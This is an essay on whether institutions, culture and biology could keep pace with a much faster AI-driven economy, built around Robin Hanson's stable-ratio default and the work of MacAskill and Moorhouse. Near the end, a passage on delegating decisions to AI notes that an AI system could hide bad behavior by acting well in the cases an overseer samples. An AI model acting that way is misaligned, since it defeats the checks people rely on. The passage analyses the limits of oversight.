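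Neither result rules out shorter horizons, because most business projects are risky. In Maresca's model, the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent, so a company deciding whether to build a factory would still need a much higher return than before. The increase is roughly threefold, while growth rises more than fivefold. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the extra return on shares rises by only about three percentage points. The safe rate also depends heavily on the assumptions. In Maresca's 2025 paper, households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, and interest rates rise well in advance.

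The historical evidence is mixed. Chow and colleagues found that higher interest rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to be followed by higher growth over the next ten to twenty years. They also found a positive link between interest rates and expected growth in survey data from 89 countries. But these records cover only about thirty years, and none of the countries came close to 30 percent growth.

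Over seven centuries, real interest rates and economic growth seem to have moved in opposite directions. Growth rose greatly, while rates fell by 0.016 percentage points a year, or about 11 points in all, according to NBER's *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective*, although the last 150 years on their own do not show the decline. Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2022), in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2021*, also found that interest rates diverged from productivity and population trends.

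Chow and colleagues, responding to Schmelzing's earlier estimates, suggest that lenders in past centuries charged more because governments often failed to repay, and that people may have become less impatient. Their explanation is plausible, since growth in consumption per person rose by only about two percentage points, and a fall in impatience (d) could easily outweigh the effect of that. But it implies that impatience has changed over time, so a rule that holds it fixed describes the past poorly. The effect of a 28-point rise in growth would be much harder for changes in impatience to offset.

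### When saving limits growth

Interest rates also affect growth itself, because they determine how much people save. Hanson's 1998 essay on the singularity combines the Ramsey rule with a simple account of investment. Let R be the yearly return on the worst project that anyone thinks worth doing, s the share of capital used to make more capital, and i the share of the return that investors keep rather than passing on to others. Population grows at n. Then

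r = i·R and g + n = s·R

If e is 1, combining these with the Ramsey rule gives

g + n = s·(d − n) / (i − s)

Hanson set d at 3 percent, n at 1.4 percent and, somewhat arbitrarily, i at one-half. Saving of 34 percent then gives total growth of 3.4 percent, which matches his figures for 1995. As s approaches i, the denominator shrinks toward zero and growth rises sharply.

| Share of capital making more capital | Return on the worst project | Total growth |
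|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% | 3.4% |
| 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 48% | 80% | 38% |

In the slow-growth economy, people's impatience determines the return on investment. If technology creates better projects, people save more and carry out more of them, until the worst project funded again returns little more than people demand for waiting. Hanson inferred that the return to investors rose only from 3 to 5 percent between 1750 and 1995, while the share of income saved rose almost fivefold. In the fast-growth economy, people are already saving nearly all they can, so growth depends on how productive their investments are and how much wealth they have to invest.

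In a slow-growing economy, growth is only loosely tied to how quickly investments pay off. Hanson points out that even if all projects paid off many times sooner, growth and the market return might hardly change. Once saving is near its limit, faster projects raise growth much more directly.

He also argues that most inventions are too narrow to bring about the switch. One studio may own the rights to the next Batman film, but many studios once competed to create a popular series, and that competition used up most of the extra profit. A technology that greatly improves some projects will set off similar competition. To raise growth much, a technology has to improve even the worst project that people undertake anywhere in the world, so it must be useful for almost everything.

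Hanson extended the trend in saving and guessed that the switch would come around 2150. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that the guess rested on only three usable data points, and that people might save more because they had become less likely to lose their savings to war or a greedy king. Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was especially doubtful. He also calculated his historical returns from the Ramsey rule instead of observing them, and the long decline in interest rates suggests that the calculated returns are wrong. The model is more useful for showing that the same technology could affect growth very differently in a slow economy and a fast one. Bostrom thought superintelligence combined with very advanced manufacturing would be useful widely enough to cause the switch. Hanson accepted that both might be useful almost everywhere, but doubted that early breakthroughs would lead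 quickly to further ones.

### Growth through the spread of innovations

An invention adds little to output until many people use it. In the October 2022 Overcoming Bias post *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson argues that better ways of spreading innovations, rather than better ways of creating them, caused each past jump in growth. Natural selection spread useful traits through reproduction, and early humans then learned to copy each other's behavior. Farmers settled in denser populations, which linked distant places through trade, travel and conquest. His best guess for industry is European science, whose experts shared techniques over long distances in mathematics and Latin.

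If he is right, the networks that speed up growth would also speed up the spread of habits and ways of organizing work. A merchant who introduces a new plow to another country can also introduce a new kind of contract, and a company that copies a rival's factory usually has to copy its working hours and supervision. This would tie parts of culture to growth even though nobody invests in them for profit.

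Hanson describes his explanations of farming and industry as uncertain. He also says that writing, computers and electronic communication did not change the growth rate when they appeared, which is awkward for the theory because all of them clearly helped ideas to spread. He suggests that they may be necessary but not sufficient. Digital technologies have also spread unusually fast while world growth has slowed, which is another difficulty for the theory. A commenter on the post objects that copying and creating are hard to separate, because people make small changes whenever they copy something.

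Aghion and colleagues give a formula for growth in a country that both invents and copies:

growth rate = v·(S − 1) + m·(1/a − 1)

Suppose a country is a fifth as productive as the world's best. Each year, a fifth of its sectors invent technology 1.1 times as good as what they had, and 1 percent copy the world's best technology. Inventing adds 2 percentage points to growth and copying adds 4. A poor country can therefore grow very fast by copying, without inventing any more often than a rich one. This helps to explain how India grows quickly with so little turnover among its firms.

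The same formula shows what happens to a follower that only copies. If the leaders grow at a rate g, the follower ends up growing at the same rate, but from a lower level:

a = m / (m + g)

If m is 5 percent and the leaders grow at 2 percent, the follower settles at 71 percent of their productivity. If the leaders grow at 24 percent and the follower copies no faster, it settles at 17 percent. To stay at 71 percent, the follower would have to copy twelve times as fast.

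A shorter delay in years is weak evidence that followers are keeping up. At 71 percent of the leaders' productivity, the follower is where the leaders were 17 years earlier, and at 17 percent it is only 8 years behind. The delay has halved, although copying has not sped up at all. Measured in doublings of the leaders' productivity, the follower has gone from half a doubling behind to two and a half doublings behind.

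Competition would force them to copy faster. A firm with 17 percent of its rivals' productivity would probably lose its customers, so most of the surviving firms would be those that had kept pace. But competition does not always speed up productivity growth. Aghion and colleagues describe research on more than 5,000 lines of business in British firms between 1987 and 1993. Where more foreign firms entered the market, productivity grew faster among British businesses close to the best in their industry and more slowly among those far behind. The leaders could fend off their new competitors by improving, while the others had little hope of catching up and so less reason to try. If growth leaves many firms or countries far behind, competition could widen the gap.

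Hanson's view also weakens one of his own forecasts. He had predicted that an economy of ems, the brain emulations in his book *The Age of Em*, would double in weeks or months. He later argued that every earlier jump in growth came from spreading innovations better. The em economy would be an exception, because he had not based his forecast on ems doing that. He still finds the forecast plausible, but this is his main doubt about it.

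### What these mechanisms cover

The four mechanisms affect business and work most strongly. In other areas, they mostly change how much money is available or how many decisions people face, rather than how long things take.

| Process | How growth could speed it up | What could keep it slow |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and buildings | Investment grows with output, and high interest rates reward fast construction | Physical wear does not depend on growth |
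| Products and firms | Better products replace old ones sooner | Growth may come from larger steps |
| Work skills | New products make old skills less valuable | People need time to learn new ones |
| Government | Revenue grows, and new products need more rulings | Few competitors can replace a slow legislature |
| Family life | Jobs and incomes change sooner | Little competition between ways of living |
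| Religion and shared customs | New ideas spread through the same networks as technology | One person can't easily change a shared custom |

Skills are the least certain of the first three. Knowledge tied to one leading product loses most of its value when another product replaces it, so a twelvefold rise in L would make such knowledge obsolete in a twelfth of the time. General skills such as arithmetic would keep their value. High interest rates would favor short courses over long degrees, unless the rewards of a degree grew with wages. None of this makes people learn faster, and human biology probably limits how much faster they could learn.

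In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson argues that competition between firms made technology, work and business change much faster, and also made work more regimented. Many people feared that the same would happen to their private lives, and they used their growing wealth to prevent it. He includes government, along with love, friendship and parenting, among the areas that have stayed relatively free from this pressure. A parliament can usually survive taking twice as long to make decisions, whereas a company that much slower than its rivals may go bankrupt.

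Shared customs are also hard to change because individuals can't easily vary them alone. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson's distinction between behavior that individuals can easily vary, such as business practices, and norms that a whole society holds in common. A shop can try a new way of paying its staff and copy whatever works, but it can't try out a different weekend because its customers and suppliers would still keep the old one.

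Customs do change without such competition, sometimes quickly, as American views on same-sex relationships did. Hanson calls this drift, because nothing makes the new customs more useful than the old ones. Elsewhere on Overcoming Bias, he says the main selection pressure left on culture is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect. A religious group whose families raised 20 percent more children than everyone else's, and whose children all kept the faith, would need about four generations, or roughly a century, to double in size relative to the rest of the population. It would take that long whether the economy doubled every twenty years or every two.

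## Is it right to assume that relative rates will stay the same?

Competition, investment and the spread of ideas tie some rates of change to economic growth, especially in business, but they leave many others only loosely tied to it. Anyone who tries to picture life in a much faster economy still has to assume something about those. The stable-ratio default amounts to this argument:

1. Most social and economic processes have a speed relative to economic growth that we can at least roughly measure.
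2. When growth sped up in the past, some of these relative rates stayed about the same, and there are plausible mechanisms that would keep them the same.
3. If we know nothing else about a process, its relative rate is about as likely to rise as to fall.
4. So if the economy speeds up by some factor, the best central guess is that the process speeds up by the same factor.
5. A specific reason to expect a particular ratio to change should override that guess.

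The fourth statement follows from the third because, if a rise and a fall are equally likely, the median forecast is no change. The second statement is meant to make the third believable. Even if every step is right, the argument gives only a median forecast, and most ratios could still end up far from it.

Hanson often reasons like this without spelling out the general argument. He comes closest in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, where he writes that if the relative rates of growth and innovation in different sectors "stay the same", then faster economic growth means faster progress toward human-level AI. This statement is conditional and covers only innovation within the economy, so applying it to courts or marriage customs goes further than he does there.

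In an interview with Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson argued that sectors should move together because the parts of the economy depend on one another and people use advances in one to improve another. Investors also put their money where improvement is cheapest, until an extra dollar earns about the same everywhere. But sectors can offer equal returns while improving at different speeds. Computer chips improved much faster than office buildings for decades, and an extra dollar could still have earned as much in either. Hanson's argument makes it unlikely that investors have overlooked an easy way to speed up one sector, but it doesn't show that relative rates will stay the same.

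### How Hanson measures exceptions

In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson answered critics of his book on ems, who said that ordinary AI would arrive within hours of the first em and leave no em era worth studying. He estimated that at past rates of progress, ordinary AI software would need two to four centuries to match people in a typical subfield. An economy that doubles every fifteen years doubles twenty times in three centuries. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, and an em economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months instead of 150 years.

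He then went through reasons why AI research might speed up by more or less than the economy.

| Proposed reason | Effect on AI progress relative to growth | Doublings left | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ems are smarter, so all innovation speeds up | None | 10 | 10 months |
| Researchers can inspect emulated brains | Less than twice as fast | More than 5 | More than 5 months |
| Half of growth comes from making more ems | Half as fast | 20 | 20 months |

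Some critics expected a far bigger effect. A million ems, each a hundred times as good as an average researcher and running a million times as fast, would replace about a thousand human researchers. Research would then progress a hundred billion times faster, so three centuries of progress at the old rate would take a tenth of a second.

Hanson replied that adding researchers brings diminishing returns. Where people have measured the effect, he says, progress grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. But the em era would still be short, because the square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and at that speed three centuries of progress would take only eight hours.

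His argument about cost is stronger. A million ems at a million times human speed would cost at least as much as a trillion ems at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them. Fast ems would speed up research in every other field that doesn't depend heavily on slow physical processes, so AI's lead over the average field would be modest.

A commenter on the post says that it has aged badly, which is true of its forecast. AI has since advanced far faster than a timetable of centuries implies, while the world economy has kept growing at about 3 percent a year. Either Hanson's estimate of past progress was much too low, or AI's relative rate rose sharply while the economy didn't speed up. He had considered reasons for the relative rate to change after ems arrived, but his calculation assumed that it would stay the same until then.

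### What counts as a specific reason

Hanson's replies suggest that a reason to override the default needs a mechanism, a direction and a rough size. "Society is complicated" has none of these. "Regulators will slow it down" has a mechanism and a direction but no size, and the size could determine whether the delay matters. A fixed two-month review hardly affects a ten-year project, but it would double the length of a project that had shrunk to two months.

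A forecaster might expect the world economy to grow ten times faster, so that its doubling time falls from 21 years to 2.1. She wants to predict how long builders will then take to finish a kind of factory that now takes 20 months. Because she has no special knowledge of construction, she centers her forecast on a tenfold speed-up and gives some probability to larger and smaller ones.

Then she learns that the concrete needs four months to harden, however fast everyone works. If the other 16 months of work speed up by a factor f, the project takes

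4 + 16/f months

Even if f were infinite, construction could speed up at most fivefold. The last two columns give the new relative rate divided by today's, so a value of 1 means construction keeps pace with growth.

| Speed-up of the work | Probability | Before she learns of the limit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10% | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 5-fold | 25% | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 10-fold | 45% | 1.00 | 0.36 |
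| 20-fold | 20% | 2.00 | 0.42 |

Her median falls from 1 to 0.36, and the chance that construction at least keeps pace falls from 65 percent to zero. Her range also narrows, because uncertainty about the other steps matters less when one step takes up most of the time. The fastest outcome was ten times as fast as the slowest, and is now two and a half times as fast.

The limit may be uncertain. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that builders will find a material that hardens almost at once, the chance of keeping pace goes back up to about 20 percent (0.3 × 65 percent).

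A process can also fall well behind the default without causing trouble. At her new median, the factory takes 5.6 months in an economy that doubles every 25 months, so the owner would still open it in less than a quarter of a doubling time.

### Too few speed-ups to learn from

In *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson counts at most three bursts of mutually reinforcing improvement in human history that substantially changed world growth rates. Good data on anything other than population exist only for the last one.

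An old rule from Laplace gives a sense of how little this can establish. If something has happened s times in n trials, and we had no opinion beforehand about how likely it was, the chance that it happens next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

A ratio that held through one speed-up has a 67 percent chance of holding through the next, and one that held through two has a 75 percent chance. Both figures assume that the next speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* quotes a passage in which Hanson's forecast of a new growth mode depends on the same condition.

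*The Great Cycle Rule* responds to worries about scarce data by arguing that we can't be very sure of the largest patterns in history but would be "crazy" to ignore them. That is reasonable as long as the forecast stays as uncertain as the data. Looking at many processes across the same transition could provide more evidence. Twenty ratios that held steady through the industrial revolution would be more convincing than one, but they would still all come from a single transition, and whatever kept them steady then might be missing next time.

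### Which history should count?

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and fears that AI will cause human extinction, has a more basic objection. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he asks whether a single 100-megaton bomb dropped by accident on New York would kill everyone on Earth. He argues that we would answer by calculating the energy released and the damage done, and that it would be silly to object that an explosion takes minutes while past economic transitions took much longer.

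Shapira can't find a rule for when such history is relevant. He suspects that people first predict what will happen by reasoning about causes and effects, then cite a historical trend if it gives roughly the same answer, which would mean the trend adds nothing.

A commenter who is evidently Hanson replies that Shapira offers "no other basis for estimating such rates". A causal account may show that AI could improve itself, but not whether that would take a week or thirty years. Another commenter compares the dispute to "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's set of past cases with a different set. Hanson groups advanced AI with farming and industry, while Shapira compares it to a pile of uranium close to a chain reaction.

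When Hanson and Shapira debated in 2024, they disagreed about what to measure. Hanson wanted to track the share of jobs that machines do more cheaply than people, while Shapira wanted to track how many kinds of goals an AI can achieve, and how well. Shapira also pointed out that Hanson's long-run series uses brain size instead of world output for the time before humans. Hanson chose brain size because it turned out to matter for what came next, but people at the start of a new trend can't know which measure will turn out to matter.

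The stable-ratio default has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which quantity to hold fixed. In *The Great Cycle Rule*, Hanson projects the length of the main cycle as a fixed fraction of the doubling time, but he projects typical group size by squaring the previous era's figure. Foragers lived in groups of about thirty, farmers in groups of a thousand and industrial people in groups of a million, so the next era would have groups of a trillion. Someone who expected group size to stay the same, or to grow by the same factor as before, would get a very different number from the same history.

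Shapira accepts one use for historical averages, which is to correct for bias. People who expect to finish a project in a month often take a year, and past projects can help them make a better estimate. People can easily make a similar mistake about economic growth by picturing an economy that doubles every two years while laws, firms and careers all move at today's speed. The default assumption that relative rates stay the same is a useful check on that mistake, but it works best where we already have part of a causal story, such as strong competition between firms, and lack only the numbers.

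### Ratios that have already moved

Output and population grew at nearly the same rate in farming societies and then separated, so at least one very important ratio has not been stable. To see how far different processes have departed from the default, suppose that each speeds up by some power k of the economy's own speed-up:

speed-up of process = (speed-up of economy)^k

A process keeps pace with the economy exactly if k is 1, and keeps the same speed in calendar years whatever the economy does if k is 0. The table shows estimates of k based on historical changes.

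| Process | Speed-up of economy | Speed-up of process | k | Implied speed-up if growth rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population growth since AD 1–1500 | 43-fold | 17-fold | 0.75 | 5.6-fold |
| Growth in scientific journals since 1750 | About 7-fold | None | 0 | None |
| Productivity growth in leading sectors, before and after 1870 | About 5-fold | 3.3-fold | 0.74 | 5.5-fold |
| Spread of new technologies, 1780s to 1970s | About 6-fold | About 6-fold | 1 | 10-fold |

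Three of these four processes fell behind the economy and none got ahead, which is a problem for the premise that a relative rate is as likely to rise as to fall. However, the four are not a random sample, and their dates match those for the economy only roughly. Ratios can also rise, since digital technologies have spread much faster since 1980 while the economy slowed, but economic growth did not cause that speedup.

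A defender of the default can give a specific reason for each failure, but people usually find these reasons after the ratio has moved. For example, women can have only so many children, and richer families came to want fewer. If any reason found later counts, no evidence could show the default to be wrong. A fairer test would list the expected exceptions and their sizes before a speed-up, then check how many of the remaining ratios hold.

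Based on this limited evidence, the central guess should probably be lower than the default. If growth rises tenfold, a process about which little is known might speed up five- or sixfold, though anything from no change to a twentyfold speed-up is quite possible. For processes under strong competition, a proportional (tenfold) speed-up is a better guess.

### Who has to give reasons?

The choice of default also determines who has the burden of proof. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that people should wait to address most problems until they take a concrete form, and that the case for acting early on AI depends on arguments that it is an exception. To illustrate, he imagines asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. His default assumption is that AI will progress much as computer science and other technologies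 have, mostly through many small improvements.

In 2026 he applied similar reasoning to nearly all worries about AI, arguing in *AI is Acceleration* that most are worries about the future, which AI may only bring sooner. For example, people already had to decide how to divide credit between those who make tools and those who use them. Each generation already watches its descendants change their values and eventually win most conflicts with their elders. Changes to our bodies and surroundings already carried some unknown risk of making us lose consciousness. He had made a similar point before, in a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson asks Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, where he compared fears of AI with fears about immigration and about young people who question tradition.

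In his 2026 post asking opponents of new technology for concrete reasons, he argues that nearly every big change of the last few centuries was unprecedented in some way, so being unprecedented doesn't make AI an exception. He also says regions that blocked big changes mostly did badly as a result.

One proposed difference that doesn't persuade him is that AI will bring faster change. He would have a point if everything sped up in proportion, because people would have as much time to adjust, relative to the pace of events, as they did before. But human lifespans would stay the same. Ten doublings of the economy take 210 years at today's pace, long enough for about eight successive generations to grow up with the changes. At ten times the pace, they take 21 years, about half of one working life.

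Hanson's own essay contains a version of this problem. He notes that lifespans and the pace of cultural change have both increased, so people with a wider range of conflicting values now live at the same time. Faster change would widen that range further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the prospect of a century's technological progress in a decade and concludes that some preparations can wait until the challenges arrive, but others can't. Facing "the same problems, only sooner" is reassuring only if the time needed to deal with them also shrinks, so it can't be used as evidence that this time will shrink.

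Someone who says that courts will speed up tenfold unless others can prove otherwise may win the argument, but they have only shifted the burden of proof without adding evidence. A forecast that leaves courts at today's speed needs just as much support, because it assumes, usually implicitly, that k is 0. It would be better to ask both sides for a value of k and a reason for it.

How strong the reason should be depends on the consequences of being wrong. A planner who only wants to hire more judges in advance needs much less evidence than one who wants to ban a technology. Hanson's record of blocked technologies is relevant to whether governments should stop a new one, but not to whether courts will keep up with growth.

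### Hanson's exception for culture

Hanson himself thinks that relative rates have changed in one large part of life, cultural evolution. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares it to driving. Whether a car stays on the road depends on its speed, the bends in the road and how quickly the driver notices and reacts. At 50 kilometers an hour, a driver who takes a second to react travels 14 meters before reacting. At 500 kilometers an hour, the same driver travels 139 meters, but one who reacts in a tenth of a second still travels only 14. Speeding up is therefore safe in this respect if reactions speed up in proportion.

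He argues that cultures stay useful to the people who hold them if there are many different ones and better ones replace the unsuccessful ones quickly enough. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease put them under constant pressure, and neighbors soon replaced any that went badly wrong. The world around them changed slowly, since population doubled only about once in a thousand years.

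Now the economy doubles in a couple of decades. Nations absorbed the peasant cultures, and one worldwide elite culture has since absorbed much of what made the nations different. Because of wealth and peace, cultures hardly ever die. People admire activists for changing shared values, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether the new values help a culture survive. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson says that people eagerly change their values about work, family and death, and do so much faster than they used to.

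Hanson is concerned about norms that a whole society shares, not technology or business practices, where innovation is at record levels. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* traces this to his view that competition between species matters more for adaptation than competition within them, and that the same is true of cultures.

Shared norms change faster than they once did, so they don't obviously lag behind the economy. But the process that weeds out harmful norms has become much slower relative to growth. On Hanson's account, it now works mainly through differences in birth rates. His example is the Amish and the Haredim, religious groups that have been doubling about every twenty years. Early Christians grew that fast for three centuries, doubling fifteen times to about 33,000 times their original number, before they took over the Roman Empire.

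At today's rate, the economy would double about 14 times in those three centuries. Hanson gives no figure for how long neighbors took to replace a failing peasant culture, but if it took a century, the economy of the time would have gone through a tenth of a doubling. Selection would then have become about 140 times slower relative to growth. An economy that grew ten times faster than today's would double about 143 times in three centuries.

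So the exception has a mechanism, a direction and at least a rough size, and it fits the rule that specific reasons override the default. But it is very large, covering much of private life and government. It also began during the last great speed-up, so it is a past case in which the ratios did not stay stable. The default is easier to defend for technology and business than for society as a whole.

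The evidence for the exception is less convincing than its logic. Hanson's best example of a harmful norm is the preference for small families, since a culture whose members have few children will shrink. He finds it plausible that drift also explains rising mental illness, complicated laws and heavy spending on medicine, but each could easily have other causes. A commenter on *AI is Acceleration* objects that Hanson never says clearly what makes a culture adaptive. If "adaptive" means lasting a long time, the old peasant cultures failed too, because modern culture replaced them.

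Hanson expects AI to change the ratio again. AIs that earned only enough to keep running would face strong selection, as peasants once did. He thinks this would strengthen selection between cultures only if AIs were free to develop cultures independent of human ones. If they were, and those cultures could spread or die out within weeks, cultural selection might speed up far more than the economy did.

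## Which processes could not keep up with an economy that doubled in months?

Past speed-ups suggest that most processes would fall somewhat behind a faster economy. Some would fall very far behind, because nobody knows how to shorten them much. Hanson's industrial economy doubles every 15 years, so an economy that doubled every year would run 15 times as fast, and one that doubled every month would run 180 times as fast. (With today's doubling time of 21 years, the factors would be 21 and 252.) The table shows how long some processes would take if they kept pace.

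| Process | Today | Output doubles yearly | Output doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of a listed company | 10 years | 8 months | 20 days |
| Business cycle | 5 years | 4 months | 10 days |
| Four-year term of office | 4 years | 97 days | 8 days |
| Median life of a constitution | 18 years | 14 months | 5 weeks |
| Pregnancy | 9 months | 18 days | 1.5 days |

In the last column, half of all listed companies would disappear within three weeks, before most of them had published quarterly accounts. Voters would choose a president every eight days, but some American states now take longer than that to finish counting votes.

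A pregnancy can't shrink to a day and a half. If a process keeps its present length D while the economy doubles every T, output grows during the process by a factor of

2^(D/T)

Output now grows by about 3.5 percent over a nine-month pregnancy. If it doubled yearly, it would grow by 68 percent. If output doubled monthly, it would double nine times during the pregnancy and be 512 times as large at birth as at conception.

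If presidential terms stayed at four years, one term would span 48 monthly doublings, enough to multiply the economy by about 281 trillion, though growth would surely run into physical limits first. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, suggests that such fast growth would last only a year or two, which still allows 12 to 24 monthly doublings. A president who took office just before this era began could still be in the same term when it ended.

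### What makes slow processes slow

Biology sets the firmest limits. Children take about 18 years to grow up, and if output doubled every year, it would grow 262,000-fold in that time. Adults also learn slowly. If technology advanced at ten times its present pace, a four-year degree would span forty years' worth of progress at today's rate. Good teaching could shorten the degree, but probably not to the five months needed to offset the faster pace. Sleep matters much less, because people can work in shifts and output would grow by less than 1 percent overnight even if it doubled every month.

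Crops are also hard to speed up. Spring wheat takes about four months from sowing to harvest, and if it sped up in proportion to an economy that doubled every month, it would have to ripen in 16 hours. Plant breeders have roughly halved the time by growing wheat under artificial light for most of the day, which gives them about six generations a year. Construction is easier to speed up because a factory can make the walls while a crew digs the foundations, though the roof still can't go on until the walls are up.

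Clinical trials show that a long process may be slow partly because speed is expensive. Suppose that 1 percent of patients have a heart attack each year, and that researchers need to see about 200 heart attacks to tell whether a drug prevents them. They need 20,000 patient-years of observation:

200 / 0.01 = 20,000

Researchers testing a drug can collect 20,000 patient-years of data by following 4,000 people for five years, 20,000 people for one year or 240,000 people for a month. A rich economy could afford the largest trial. But a month-long trial could not reveal a side effect that takes three years to appear, or show whether the drug still works after five years, however many patients it included.

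Other delays come from rules that specify a number of days or years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. During the Covid pandemic, its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because of this rule. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow by 41 percent in those 15 days. Terms of office and court filing deadlines are also fixed by the calendar.

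Treaties depend more on reaching agreement than on a fixed schedule. The last major treaty on outer space has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged, or about four doublings at Hanson's fifteen-year rate. If output doubled monthly, a treaty that lasted four doublings would need replacing every four months, and negotiators would have to finish each new one within that time.

### A century of technology in a decade

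*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, makes the fullest case for an uneven speed-up. They think AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, while human decisions and institutions stay slow. Their claim is about technology, so it doesn't require output to double in months.

They start from a simple model of research:

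growth rate of technology = a·S^0.75·A^(−2.4)

S is total research effort, A is the level of technology, and a is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and −2.4 accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. When growth is steady, technology grows at 0.75/2.4 times the rate of research effort. Research effort has grown by about 4 percent a year, which implies that technology grows by about 1.25 percent a year.

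Progress ten times as fast means growth of 12.5 percent, and sustaining that takes a 40 percent yearly rise in research effort. Getting up to that pace at once takes an initial jump of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5 times. Over a decade, research effort therefore has to grow by a factor of

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows ten million-fold in the decade after it matches the human total. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for shortages of laboratories and physical labor, but the projected growth is still a thousand times larger.

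A footnote in the same paper shows how much of this surplus depends on the model. Some experiments have to happen one after another because each depends on the result of the last. If extra researchers first take on everything that can be done at the same time, the pace of progress might rise only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times as much research would then speed up technological progress about 13-fold, which is barely enough for a century of progress in a decade, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

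The gains would also be very uneven within science. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would advance fastest, because researchers in these fields can replace most experiments with reasoning or simulation. Particle physics and drug development would advance more slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that fields could average a century's worth of progress in a decade even if medicine did not advance.

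Governments would have much less time to make decisions about nuclear weapons. In a thought experiment that compresses the century from 1925 into ten years, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926. The Manhattan Project begins that October, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The world then comes close to nuclear war more than once a year on average. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

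The missile crisis example speeds up the politics as well as the technology. If only technology sped up, Kennedy and Khrushchev would still think at human speed, and they could take 13 days over the crisis if nothing forced them to hurry. But in 1962 part of the pressure came from Soviet crews preparing missiles in Cuba for launch. If machines had done that work in a tenth of the time, the Americans would have had much less time to decide, without being able to think any faster. So the danger is greatest where technology sets the deadline, because people can extend the deadlines they set for one another.

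Faster growth would also make slow problems arrive sooner. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, human energy use is about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and if fusion plants produced half as much power as that sunlight delivers, they would eventually warm the planet by tens of degrees. Reaching that level would take a 5,000-fold increase in energy use, or a little over 12 doublings. Governments would have more than 180 years to agree on a limit if energy use doubled every fifteen years, but only about a year if it doubled every month.

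The idea that technology changes faster than the rules for living with it is much older. In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn called the delay "cultural lag". His main example was compensation for injured workers in the United States. He judged that industrial accidents were common enough to need new laws by 1850–70, but most states passed them only around 1915. World output doubled once or twice in between, so if it doubled every month, a comparable delay would last six to eight weeks. In a 1924 review, *Social Change*, the psychologist Floyd Allport found the idea convincing but objected to treating culture as something separate from what people do. The idea stayed popular until the 1950s, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*. Critics called it subjective, and the length of a lag does depend on when someone thinks the law should have changed.

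### Handing decisions to AI

Institutions could speed up by using AI themselves. Much of a court case or a treaty negotiation consists of reading, drafting and waiting for answers, and AI could cut most of that to minutes. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could use their own side's secrets to find a deal, report only the deal and then forget the secrets. Human diplomats can't do that, so they spend a long time hiding how much they would concede.

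MacAskill and Moorhouse think new institutions and treaties might still take years to negotiate, even with help from AI far smarter than people. Political leaders would serve terms of several years and rely partly on what they had learned before the changes began. Some might distrust the AI's advice or accept only the parts they liked. When the paper appeared in 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available AI models.

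How much time AI saves depends on whether a person still has to approve the result. Imagine an official who reads every application to sell a new chemical. If the number of applications doubles every month and she reads at the same speed, after a year she can read only one in 4,096. An AI system could read the rest and pass on the ones she would want to see, but she would then depend on it to know what she was missing.

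She could regain some control by checking a random sample of decisions. A sample of a thousand reveals the system's usual error rate about equally well whether it makes a million decisions or a billion, so she could keep track of common mistakes without working any faster. But if one decision in a million is disastrous, the sample has only about a 0.1 percent chance of including one, while a billion decisions would include about a thousand. An AI system could also hide bad behavior by behaving well in the kinds of cases she was likely to check.

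People could lose most of their influence over their governments, economies and cultures even if every individual decision were sensible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes what it calls "value erosion", in which people willingly hand over one function after another because AI performs each of them better. Competitors who refused would fall behind, so they do the same.

Human officials can refuse to carry out an order, and even a dictator needs many people to cooperate. A government run by loyal AI systems could act much faster, but nobody inside it could slow down a bad order. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think developers should decide early what an AI system should do if, for example, a president's orders seem to conflict with the constitution.

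Delegating to AI works best for tasks where people care only about the result, such as checking a tax return or scheduling a hearing, and works badly where human participation is the purpose. An AI system might predict the result of an election in a second, but the voters would not have chosen anyone. A jury could read an AI summary of the evidence, but if it also adopted the AI's verdict, defendants would no longer have a trial by their peers.

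### Rewriting the calendar

Another reply is that people wrote the rules about days and years, so they can change them. In *Flexible Law Wins*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that a new growth mode would take over within about five years and quickly conflict with existing laws. He expects it to grow first where a few decision makers can change the rules quickly and promise to keep the changes. Places that need years of discussion before making even small changes would miss out.

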